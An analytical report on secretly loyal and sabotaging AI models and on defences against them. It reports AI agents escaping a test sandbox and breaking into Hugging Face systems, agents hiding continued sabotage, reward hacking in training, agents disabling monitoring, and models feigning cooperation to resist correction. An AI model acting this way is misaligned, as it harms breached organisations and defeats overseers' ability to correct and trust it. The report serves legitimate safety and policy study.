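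The loyalty also has to survive later training. If training takes a year and the attacker adds the loyalty in the ninth month, the remaining three months of legitimate training might remove it. Banerjee concludes that the attacker must also teach the model to resist correction, including by pretending to cooperate when someone tries to train the loyalty out. The attacker can't reliably avoid the problem by waiting until training ends, because companies keep training their models after release.

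This makes the attack harder than the three conditions suggest. The attacker needs a model that resists everyone's corrections, possibly including his own if his plans change. A developer may also test for this resistance without suspecting a secret loyalty. If the developer trains a model to change an unimportant habit and finds that it only pretends to have changed, the developer has reason to look further.

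### Is secret loyalty easier to defend against than misalignment?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalty is strictly easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires bad goals without anyone planting them. His five reasons are stronger for loyalties planted by outsiders and junior employees than for those planted by the executives he worries about.

A method for planting a loyalty may also provide a way to detect it. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could plant the same loyalty in their own model, study the traces it leaves, and look for them in other models. The attacker also has to check that his work succeeded, so the loyalty can't be completely undetectable. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, possible but not necessarily likely. That caution is justified, because defenders may not know which method the attacker used, and he could check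 the result with a question that only he knows to ask.

He also suggests monitoring what people ask AI to do. By the time secret loyalties are dangerous, he expects attackers to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work. Someone would have to tell it what to do, in fairly plain language and in enough detail to direct the attack. A company could search its chat logs for such requests, which may be much easier than understanding the work of an AI far more capable than its overseers.

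This seems useful against an engineer who acts alone. But a person could split the request into parts that look harmless separately, and a state could prepare the poisoned data on its own computers, so the company's logs would never contain the instruction. An executive may be able to exempt his conversations from logging or decide who reads the logs, so they would protect against executives only if someone outside their control kept them.

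A third argument is that models from different companies can check one another. A single attacker probably can't get into every AI company, so if one model is loyal to John Doe, its rivals probably aren't. A government that distrusts one model could have Claude, Gemini and GPT work on the same problem and examine each other's answers. This protects less against misalignment, because every company may fail if aligning AI turns out to be extremely hard, though Banerjee allows for a middle case in which some succeed and others don't.

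Cross-checks between models would work well when a correct answer exists and a disloyal one is clearly wrong. For example, two other models could examine a piece of software and find the same flaw. Cross-checks would work less well for advice on policy or investment, where honest models disagree anyway. Suppose two models would disagree on 50 of every 1,000 tasks if both were honest, and a secret loyalty in one of them causes one more disagreement. An investigator would have to examine 51 disagreements, and the one caused by the loyalty might not stand out.

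The models may be less independent than their owners, because poisoned public text, or text written by a compromised model, could affect several of them at once. A rival's model may also have no access to the most dangerous uses, since a company that automates its research inside an isolated network is unlikely to let a competitor's AI inspect the work.

Banerjee himself identifies the largest gap in cross-checks. He thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others. Rivals' models might then be unable to follow the leading model's reasoning, in which case the government couldn't tell a disloyal answer from one the weaker models had failed to understand. He still considers cross-checks worth having, but doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

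His fourth argument is that defenders need to catch each principal only once. If a company traces a secret loyalty to one of its researchers, it can dismiss him and repeat the training with more confidence, and other companies can refuse to hire him. With misalignment there is nobody to dismiss, and the next training run may produce the same fault for the same reasons.

This assumes that the person who plants the loyalty is the person it serves. A foreign intelligence service can lose one engineer and recruit another, as Banerjee partly concedes in saying that states are hard to expel and prosecute. The loyalty may also be hard to trace, because an attacker could make a model serve an innocent rival to incriminate him. Investigators would need to know both who changed the training data and whose interests the model advanced.

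The word "strictly" has a more general problem. A secret loyalty, unlike misalignment, has a planner outside the model who can prepare for the defenders' tests and may know exactly which ones the company runs. A secret loyalty gives defenders more places to look, but an intelligent opponent controls some of those places.

### Searching for the principal

Banerjee also argues that defenders can list the people a secretly loyal model might serve, whereas a misaligned model could have almost any goal. He counts about 25 people worth testing for first, drawn from senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone with technical access to training at the leading companies would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

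The first number looks too small. Three officials from each of the four hostile states and two leaders from each of five AI companies make 22, which leaves three places for the United States and all its allies. The principal could also be a state, a company or a political party, and testing for loyalty to a president might miss loyalty to the party that will choose his successor.

Even an incomplete list of possible principals would help. Lamerton and Roger found that auditing small models' outputs revealed little unless the auditor knew the principal, while reviewing the training data turned up poisoned examples. An auditor with only the finished model can test it with each name on the list, in situations where that person has something to gain.

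The number of trials is the number of principals times the number of situations times the number of repetitions. The table assumes 40 situations and 20 repetitions for each pair of principal and situation. It also assumes that 1 per cent of pairs look suspicious by chance.

| Principals | Pairs to test | Trials | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 200 |
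| 2,000 | 80,000 | 1,600,000 | 800 |

If each automated trial cost $1, the shortest search would cost $20,000 and the longest $1.6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford the longest search, though a university might not. Investigating the 800 false alarms would probably be a bigger nuisance than paying for the trials.

The circumstances are a bigger difficulty than the principals, because a list of suspected principals has some natural limit, but nobody can list every circumstance in which a model might help one of them. If a loyalty needed two of the 40 circumstances at once, there would be 780 combinations to try. The search would then take 390,000 trials for 25 principals and 31.2 million for 2,000. An attacker can add another condition with far less effort than an auditor needs to test for it.

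Twenty trials may also be too few. The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, if it appears in a fraction *p* of the relevant conversations, is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

This gives an 88 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that appears one time in ten, but only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one that appears one time in a hundred. The true chance would be lower still if the model recognised the test and withheld the behaviour.

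The auditor also needs a baseline. A model may praise a president simply because its training text contains such praise, so the auditor should test the model on similar people in the same situation and compare the results. With Grok 4, the auditor could have asked the same political questions and counted how often the model searched for the views of Musk and of other technology company owners. This test would have taken little effort and would very likely have revealed, before release, the model's tendency to search for Musk's views.

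Someone independent has to draw up the list. It should include the head of the company that made the model, so that person shouldn't choose the auditor, approve the situations or decide whether anyone sees the results.

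## AI agents as intruders: evaluations and incidents of 2026

Besides people who want to give a model a secret loyalty, Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI systems as possible attackers, because such a system might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle". The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, and they are concerned that companies are giving AI agents more and more of the work of building new models. A misaligned agent could poison its successor's training data or the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It could also corrupt the tests meant to expose the problem. The company would then put the successor to work on the next model, and each generation would be more capable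 than the last.

### What the attack requires

An agent's motive for tampering with its successor could be as simple as completing a task, although people usually imagine that it wants to preserve its own goals. Suppose a company asks an agent to raise a new model's test score, and the agent finds it easier to alter the test than to improve the model. If it secretly alters the test, it has made an unauthorised change to the successor's development without caring about the successor's goals.

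To tamper with a model, an agent also needs access to the data, the training code, the reward model or the tests, and enough skill to make a change that has the intended effect. The change must then pass review and survive any later training. An agent that works on post-training would have an insider's advantage, since the sleeper agents experiment showed that backdoors added late can survive safety training.

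Sabotage is easier than subversion, because an agent can ruin a safety experiment with one plausible mistake that nobody corrects. To pass on its goals, the agent has to make its successor learn exactly those goals, not a broader or slightly different version. Banerjee expects human attackers to have this problem too. The agent may also be unable to describe its own goals well enough to write training examples for them.

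All of these conditions must hold for the same system at the same time. The evidence from 2026 comes from several systems, and most of it concerns only one or two conditions.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The most direct test of motive is in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and early versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Each model played a research agent inside an AI company and carried out whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether it threatened the model's continued operation.

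Souly and colleagues explain the last of these in their case study for the institute. In some tasks the research would change or monitor the model under test, and in others it concerned a different model. Comparison tasks kept the threat but replaced the safety research with general research. If a model did bad work only when the research was about safety and might change the model itself, the motive would be fairly clear.

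UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. AI graders read the transcripts and people checked the few cases the graders flagged, which UK AISI attributed to grader errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had.

The institute then made misbehaviour easier by having a separate model start a sabotage attempt before the model under test took over. The model under test could report and correct the earlier steps or continue the sabotage.

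| Model | Continued the sabotage | Hid it, among continued attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to measure |

The last column covers only attempts whose history already contained reasoning about sabotage. It gives the share in which the model's private reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the others.

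Finding no sabotage in the 297 scenarios doesn't rule out a low rate. If each scenario ran once, a model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance of sabotaging none of them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic says it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. At a rate of one in 10,000, about three of those agents would be sabotaging their tasks.

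The larger problem is that models can tell when somebody is testing them. The research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Opus 4.7, the model with the cleanest record, spontaneously mentioned being tested in 21.7 per cent of its unprompted runs, the highest rate the institute had recorded. When researchers asked afterwards, every model identified all the sabotage transcripts as tests. Recognising a test when asked doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaved differently because of it, but it makes the zeros less reassuring. The continuation test has a further weakness, because a model may notice that it didn't write the earlier steps and so have little reason to continue them.

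Other simulations have produced sabotage. Anthropic set up a fictional alignment project at an AI company to study models that secretly change the work instead of refusing or raising the alarm. One of the transcripts features Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report, updated in November, on covert underperformance in safety research tasks. UK AISI's result therefore can't be generalized to all frontier models, though it is still good evidence that the four models it tested did not readily sabotage research.

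### Whether reviewers would notice

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested the review stage by having a human expert play the saboteur. The expert ran ten new safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions of them. Human auditors had 90 minutes, AI assistance and the full record of the work for each version they reviewed.

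The human auditors did little better than guessing. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 per cent of the time, and they fully identified only 17 per cent of the faults. The best AI auditors seem to have done better (Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent), but the differences could be due to chance. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 that the human auditors flagged would be honest.

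One person devised all the sabotage and already knew the honest result of each experiment, an advantage that a real saboteur might lack. The auditors also had advantages over an AI company reviewing thousands of its own projects, because they knew that about half the projects they audited were sabotaged and could study each one closely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

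The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its 26 August technical report that it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of that environment on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

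The agents seem to have been trying to get a good test result. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents could not solve them, so they went looking for answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the agents were trying to influence a later model.

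OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrustworthy AI, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page report focuses on how the agents worked together through the message board, and OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excludes the preceding weeks, when OpenAI missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They closed the gaps they knew about, and security tests resumed two days later.

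OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, and the people who received the June alert underestimated it.

### What the agents altered

For AI integrity, it matters more what the agents changed than what they read.

| Target | What the agents did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's public platform | Published datasets of their own and placed private data in public repositories | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets |
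| Hugging Face's private source code | Modified one repository and proposed the change | Nobody merged or released it |
| OpenAI's software store | Replaced a trusted copy of a test environment with their own version | OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it |
| An OpenAI security test in progress | Took over part of the test's machinery | OpenAI began stopping the tests within the hour |

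Neither company reports any changes to model weights or training datasets. Hugging Face made its statement only days after the attack, while it was still assessing the damage to partners' and customers' data, so the statement is weaker evidence than the results of a finished investigation would be. It also covered only public models, public datasets and released software, so it could be accurate even though agents had changed private source code.

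The replaced test environment is the incident closest to an attack on integrity. An AI agent carried out a swap attack on software that OpenAI used to measure its models. According to OpenAI, the agent was trying to gain control of its assigned target to complete its task. If the substitute had run, it could have misled OpenAI about a model's abilities, but it would not have changed the model.

OpenAI's investigation did find a way that a model can acquire bad conduct without any tampering. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Agents also probed systems they weren't supposed to touch more often as a training run that contributed to the main research model progressed. That model had also trained while the message board and the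 unintended internet access were available.

Nobody planned this, so it wasn't subversion. It may be harder to prevent, though, because the model could learn to cheat even if all the data and code were the approved versions, and a developer looking for tampering would find no altered files to restore.

On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. UK AISI had defended its continuation test by arguing that one model might inherit another's unfinished work, including its misconduct. This happened at OpenAI within months, although the agents continued a break-in rather than the sabotage of research.

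### Anthropic's breaches and later disclosures

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked outsiders. On 30 July the company disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

In UK AISI's tests, however, Opus 4.7 never continued a sabotage attempt. The two findings are compatible, because a model may decline to undermine safety research and still attack a company when it is trying to complete a security exercise. One kind of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of another.

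Pistillo and colleagues also cite OpenAI's October disclosure that some of its agents had launched other agents with monitoring switched off, and METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, which discusses simple ways to disable monitoring at Anthropic. These reports are more relevant to successor tampering than another break-in would be, since an agent that can avoid monitoring has a better chance of getting a change past review. But the conduct they describe is evasion, and Pistillo and colleagues discuss the corruption of a successor only as a possibility.

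### How much of the research AI already does

An agent can tamper with a successor only if it works on the successor or can get into the systems where others work on it. The available figures suggest that many agents already work on successors, though nearly all of those figures come from the companies themselves.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code merged into its codebase and that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in its research organisation.

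These numbers can be misleading. Writing 90 per cent of the code doesn't mean making 90 per cent of the important decisions. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Outside checks have been limited, and Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far.

Even so, people can't read most of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. At that rate, reviewers would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 extra flags from an incident, though Anthropic would presumably bring in more people.

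A developer can protect a training run without reading 100 million transcripts if its access rules control the few places where somebody can change the data or the code. Judging the danger by the share of transcripts people read overstates it in this respect. But people also need time to act. In one incident in September, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run.

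### Whether models lack the ability

In early 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that models probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to attack a successor's integrity, but might soon acquire them. Much of that judgement is now out of date. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, worked towards a goal for days and shared what they learned. They were aware enough of their situation to work out where answers to their test might be. They also gained administrator control in a research environment that OpenAI used for both training and evaluation.

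An agent with that level of control could plausibly have sabotaged a training job, if only by making it fail. That would be model sabotage by an AI system, and the agent would not need to understand what the new model was learning. It is less clear whether the same agent could pass on its goals to the new model. An agent breaking into a computer quickly finds out whether a password works, but one that alters training data may wait weeks to find out what the new model learned. By then people may have changed the data or trained the behaviour away.

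Agents could learn to backdoor models sooner by practising on small ones, as a human insider could, and by following published research on backdoors. The remaining obstacle may therefore be more the difficulty of running such experiments unnoticed than a lack of intelligence. Hiding the experiments will get easier if companies let agents choose their own experiments and use computing power without approval.

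OpenAI's models were also least restrained in the research environment. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software used in the company's coding product cut its tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. If that result holds, much of the misconduct was avoidable, and a model's good behaviour with customers is weak evidence of how it would behave while helping to train its successor.

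The July incidents show that AI agents can break into systems and alter them. To show that an agent had deliberately subverted a successor, investigators would need records tracing a change in the training process to that agent. They would also need evidence of its purpose, such as its written reasoning or the same choice in repeated trials, because a careless agent can corrupt a dataset by accident. Finally, they would have to train the successor with and without the change and compare the results. For a frontier model this could cost as much as the original run, so they would probably have to use a smaller copy.

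## A 2026 defence programme: what it would check and what it would cost

Investigators can trace a change in a model to an agent, an engineer or an executive only if the company kept good records before anything went wrong. Such records make up much of the defence programme Banerjee and Aarne propose. They want companies to protect their training systems, check their data and examine the model at every stage. Since none of this can prove that a model is clean, they also want companies to monitor models after release and limit what the models can do.

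In his earlier essay *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee called the problem "very tractable" and expected the main bottleneck to be raising awareness of the countermeasures and implementing them. The report, however, describes every part of the programme as significantly underdeveloped. Both views are partly right, because some parts need only engineering work and others need discoveries. For example, a company can already compare its running model with an approved copy, but nobody has a reliable way to recognise poisoned data that looks harmless.

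### Checking the model in service

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so an attacker can't keep adjusting a poisoned model until it matches the real one. A company could use this as follows:

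1. The people who approve a model compute the hash of its weights and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature.
2. They keep the signed hash where the staff who run the servers can't change it.
3. At unpredictable times, each server computes the hash of the weights it is using. If the result differs from the signed hash, the company takes the server out of service.

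This catches a swap attack whether the substitute is a worse model or a disloyal one, and the same check works for the system prompt. It takes fairly little computing time. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte model, and several processors could share the work. The main nuisance is that companies often serve compressed versions of a model and would have to approve each one separately, because each has its own hash.

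An administrator who controls a server could make it report the approved hash while it runs something else. So Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run the check through a hardware-enforced channel, where the server's own software can't change the answer.

However, the check can only compare files, whatever hardware it uses. If the company approves a poisoned model by mistake, every later check will confirm that the poisoned version is still in place. In the imagined 2028 attack on a coding agent, every server would have passed the check for nine months.

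### Checking a model that keeps changing

During training there is no approved file to compare with, but each version of the weights follows from the one before. In its simplest form, a training step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ, bₜ)

where wₜ is the weights at step *t*, bₜ is the batch of data, η is the step size and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Real training rules are more elaborate, but the principle is the same. An auditor who has the old weights, the data, the code, the settings and the random seeds can repeat the step and compare the results.

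In practice the results rarely match exactly because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Training chips add enormous quantities of numbers in an order that can vary, and the differences grow from step to step. Engineers can make the chips use a fixed order, but this may slow the run. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training that repeats exactly.

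If training did repeat exactly, an auditor could check a sample of it. Suppose a company divides a $200 million run into 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats ten of them, chosen at random, for about $2 million. If an attacker interfered with 50 segments, the auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of detecting the interference. Repeating 100 segments raises this to over 99 per cent but costs $20 million. Even with 100 segments repeated, an attacker who changed only one segment would escape nine times out of ten.

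Signed checkpoints would help with some of these brief attacks. If the company signs each checkpoint's hash together with the previous one's, nobody can replace an old checkpoint later without breaking the chain of hashes. The auditor can also confirm, with little work, that each segment started from exactly the weights the previous one ended with. An attacker would have to make the change inside a segment or obtain the signing key.

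Repeating a step protects against unrecorded changes, such as edited weights or an extra batch of data. It doesn't protect against poisoned web pages that the company collected and recorded as usual, because the auditor would train on the same pages and get the same poisoned model.

### What it costs to keep the evidence

Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to save the weights before and after every training step, along with the gradients, settings, random seeds and data. They admit this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Restarting training from a saved copy also requires the optimiser's state, which for a common optimiser adds about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes for this model.

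| Copies kept | Weights only | Weights and optimiser state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| 1,000 | 2 petabytes | 14 petabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 2 exabytes | 14 exabytes |

If hard drives cost $20 a terabyte, storing a thousand 2-terabyte copies of the weights would take $40,000 of drives, and storing a million would take $40 million. Writing the copies may be harder than buying the drives. If training takes a million steps over 100 days, saving a copy at every step means writing 2 terabytes every 8.6 seconds, or about 230 gigabytes a second continuously. Saving a thousand copies would mean writing one every 2.4 hours.

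A company could keep a thousand copies and a hash for each of the million steps. The hashes would take up only 32 megabytes. To check a step, an auditor would start from the last copy saved before it, repeat the training up to that step and compare the hashes. This again requires training that repeats exactly, so better repeatability would also save a lot of storage. Computing a hash at every step would still slow the run, and each saved copy is another that could be stolen.

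Storing all the training text takes much less space than storing every version of the model's weights. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens come to 400 terabytes, the same as 200 copies of the weights. Companies that can't keep every version can still keep all the text.

### Records of the data

Banerjee and Aarne want the company to record a stable address and collection time for every web page in the training data, and to record which model wrote any model-generated text, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own output. They would also log every filter and conversion, and look for ways for data vendors to prove who had handled the material.

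These records help mainly after somebody has found a problem, because a poisoned page can have a correct address and date. Suppose a company learns in June that intruders controlled one of its vendors in February. With good records, it can list everything the vendor sent that month and every checkpoint trained on it. Without them, it may have to distrust the whole training run. An insider who writes the records can falsify them, and an outsider can put poisoned pages on an ordinary-looking website without having to falsify any records.

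Write-once storage lets people read data but not change it, so an attacker has to poison the dataset before the company stores it. It would also guarantee that the data hasn't changed, which Banerjee needs for his idea of feeding all the training data back through the finished model. However, companies sometimes have to delete text for privacy or copyright reasons. They would need an exception for this, which an insider could abuse to remove evidence.

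Under the programme, several people would have to approve any change to the data, the filters or the deployed model. This would stop an engineer acting alone, unless they hid the harmful change in a long, tedious one that colleagues approved without reading.

The filters themselves need testing. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that the company knows are malicious, since a filter that lets them through may have been attacked. But an insider who knows which samples the company planted can make sure the weakened filter still catches those, and a filter that passes the test may still miss a kind of poison that nobody has thought of.

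### Auditing earlier versions

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to test every checkpoint, both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. One advantage is that a model that acquires a secret loyalty halfway through training may not yet recognise a test or understand why it should hide anything, while the finished model may do both. But an early checkpoint may be too weak to act on the loyalty at all, and if the attacker adds it in the last week of training, earlier checkpoints won't contain it.

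Old checkpoints are most useful once auditors know what they are looking for. If they find a backdoor in a finished model and have 1,000 checkpoints, they can test the 500th to see which half of the training run introduced it. Each further test halves the range again, so about ten tests identify the checkpoint where the backdoor first appeared, provided it didn't come and go. In a run of 100 trillion tokens, this narrows the search to the 100 billion or so that the model was trained on just before that checkpoint.

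A hundred billion tokens is still a huge amount of text. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the examples that caused a known behaviour as an open problem, though they consider it easier than filtering out every kind of poison. If the company also runs its usual benchmarks at each checkpoint, it can see when a sabotaged model began to fall behind and stop the run before paying for the rest of it.

| Measure | Sabotage or subversion | Who can defeat it |
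|---|---|---|
| Hash checks on the running model | Both, if the change came after approval | Anyone who tampered earlier, or an administrator who controls the check |
| Repeating training steps | Both, if the change is missing from the records | An outsider who poisons public data |
| Signed checkpoints | Both | An insider with the signing key |
| Data provenance | Both, mainly after discovery | An outsider with a plausible website, or an insider who writes the records |
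| Write-once storage | Both | Anyone who poisons the data before the company stores it |
| Approval by several people | Both | Staff who conspire, or an executive who can replace the approvers |
| Planted samples | Both, if the attack weakened a filter | An insider who knows the samples |
| Checkpoint audits | Subversion, and sabotage that lowers test scores | An attacker who adds a rare trigger late in training |

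The hash check should come first. It is cheap, and without it a company may audit one model while its customers use another.

### Slow work, unread logs and powerful executives

Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures would slow researchers down, which is why companies avoid them. They propose research into less disruptive versions. Some of the cost is already modest. If 500 engineers each change a dataset three times a week and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take 500 hours a week, or the full time of about 12 people. A frontier company can afford 12 people, but it may be less willing to have 500 engineers waiting for approval. AI agents could also soon submit far more changes than people can review.

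Research can't remove all of this friction, because some of it is the protection. A reviewer who approves everything within seconds isn't checking anything.

A second objection is that nobody will read the logs. OpenAI's staff looked at an alert weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the tests continue, and most records get less attention than that. Banerjee and Aarne reply that a log of changes to the data lets investigators work out what happened once someone finds a problem. That is a good reason to keep logs, but reading them afterwards doesn't prevent the damage. A company could make the logs more useful by setting automatic alarms for a few events that should never occur, such as an engineer approving his own change to a filter.

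Executives are harder to deal with because they can often override the controls. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Their best internal safeguard is to have someone independent confirm that the model being deployed matches the approved one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* goes further and asks developers to apply "zero-trust governance" to their training systems, under which nobody, including executives, would get access because of rank.

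The chief executive must not be able to dismiss whoever enforces the rule. An outside auditor, for example, could hold one of two keys needed to sign a model for release, so that no executive could release a model alone. The auditor could also delay an urgent repair. That risk seems acceptable for models that governments and armies use, though companies would probably resist the arrangement.

### The four policy proposals

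In a **red-team exercise**, experts play the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne model their proposed exercises on Eligible Receiver 97, in which a team from the US National Security Agency (NSA) used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and led to what eventually became US Cyber Command.

Few people are good at both breaking into networks and poisoning models, so Banerjee and Aarne propose two kinds of exercise. Intelligence agencies would try to get into a company's data and training systems. Private security firms would start with access and try to sabotage or subvert a model, using a replica to avoid ruining a real training run. These firms would know all the defences in the early rounds, then lose their advantages one by one until the company could stop them. This would show the minimum defence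 the company needs.

One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the exercises could become mandatory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government classes as critical infrastructure. A mandate would be hard to reconcile with Banerjee and Aarne's promise to avoid regulatory burdens, but an exercise that only confident companies join wouldn't reveal much.

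They aren't sure how to test poisoning during pre-training. This leaves a large gap, because an outsider with no access to the company would attack this way.

**Security standards.** NIST would write voluntary standards at the three levels of protection described earlier. One useful element is attestation, which proves to users which model and system prompt they are using. It would have let readers of Grok's published prompts confirm that Grok was running on the same text. Banerjee and Aarne would extend attestation to prove that a company trained a model on its published rules of conduct. This is much harder because the proof must cover the whole training process rather than one file.

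The Department of Homeland Security would run an **information-sharing centre** where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies could warn one another about attacks. For example, companies would report new poisoning methods, and agencies would report which states were behind them. Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for this sharing, because existing antitrust exemptions may not cover information about attacks on models.

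The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagrees that a new institution is needed. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective. All six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have already signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But this private agreement leaves out xAI, whose chatbot had the best-known unauthorised prompt changes, and the government agencies that know most about foreign spies. The Forum too wants clearer guidance on antitrust law.

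**Research programmes.** Government agencies that fund high-risk research would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting subversion, securing training systems and getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. Banerjee and Aarne suggest attracting good people with an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and part-time posts of one or two days a week. The programme on detecting subversion would build on TrojAI, an earlier US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models.

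### The $250 million pilot

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a larger version of the same idea. A new AI Security Office would spend $250 million on a pilot on sleeper agents, a term IFP defines broadly to include models that become unreliable when triggered. Attacking teams would test how leading companies select data and train models after pre-training, and defending teams would assess the available tools and look for gaps. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense would choose the director. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, and outside organisations would do about 80 per cent of the work.

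If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars over several years. The pilot's price is reasonable given what it would protect, since training a single frontier model can cost about as much.

IFP argues for a single, well-funded office because frontier companies are racing one another, non-profits and TrojAI are too small, and TrojAI also works too far from the companies. IFP also claims that there is no known strategy for detecting or preventing sleeper agents. That is too strong after the scanners and contests of 2026, though none of those methods can yet show that a frontier model has no sleeper agent in it. The proposal's narrow focus is a more practical worry, because a team that spends its money looking for triggers may learn little about a loyalty that needs no trigger, or about sabotage that makes a model slightly worse at everything.

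### What governments had adopted by late 2026

By early November 2026 the US government had taken up parts of all this, mostly in voluntary form and mostly for related problems.

| Proposal | Closest measure in place | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | Government tests of frontier models | Attacks on the systems that train them |
| Security standards | Ten voluntary practices, a draft on data centres, planned guidance on incidents | A graded standard for integrity |
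| Information-sharing centre | A clearinghouse for software flaws, and the industry's own agreement | A government channel for attacks on models |
| Research programmes | TrojAI, which came before the proposals | The scale and close work with developers that IFP wants |

The tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with fewer safeguards so it can measure what the models can do. Measuring capabilities is a different task from trying to poison a model or break into the place where a company trains it.

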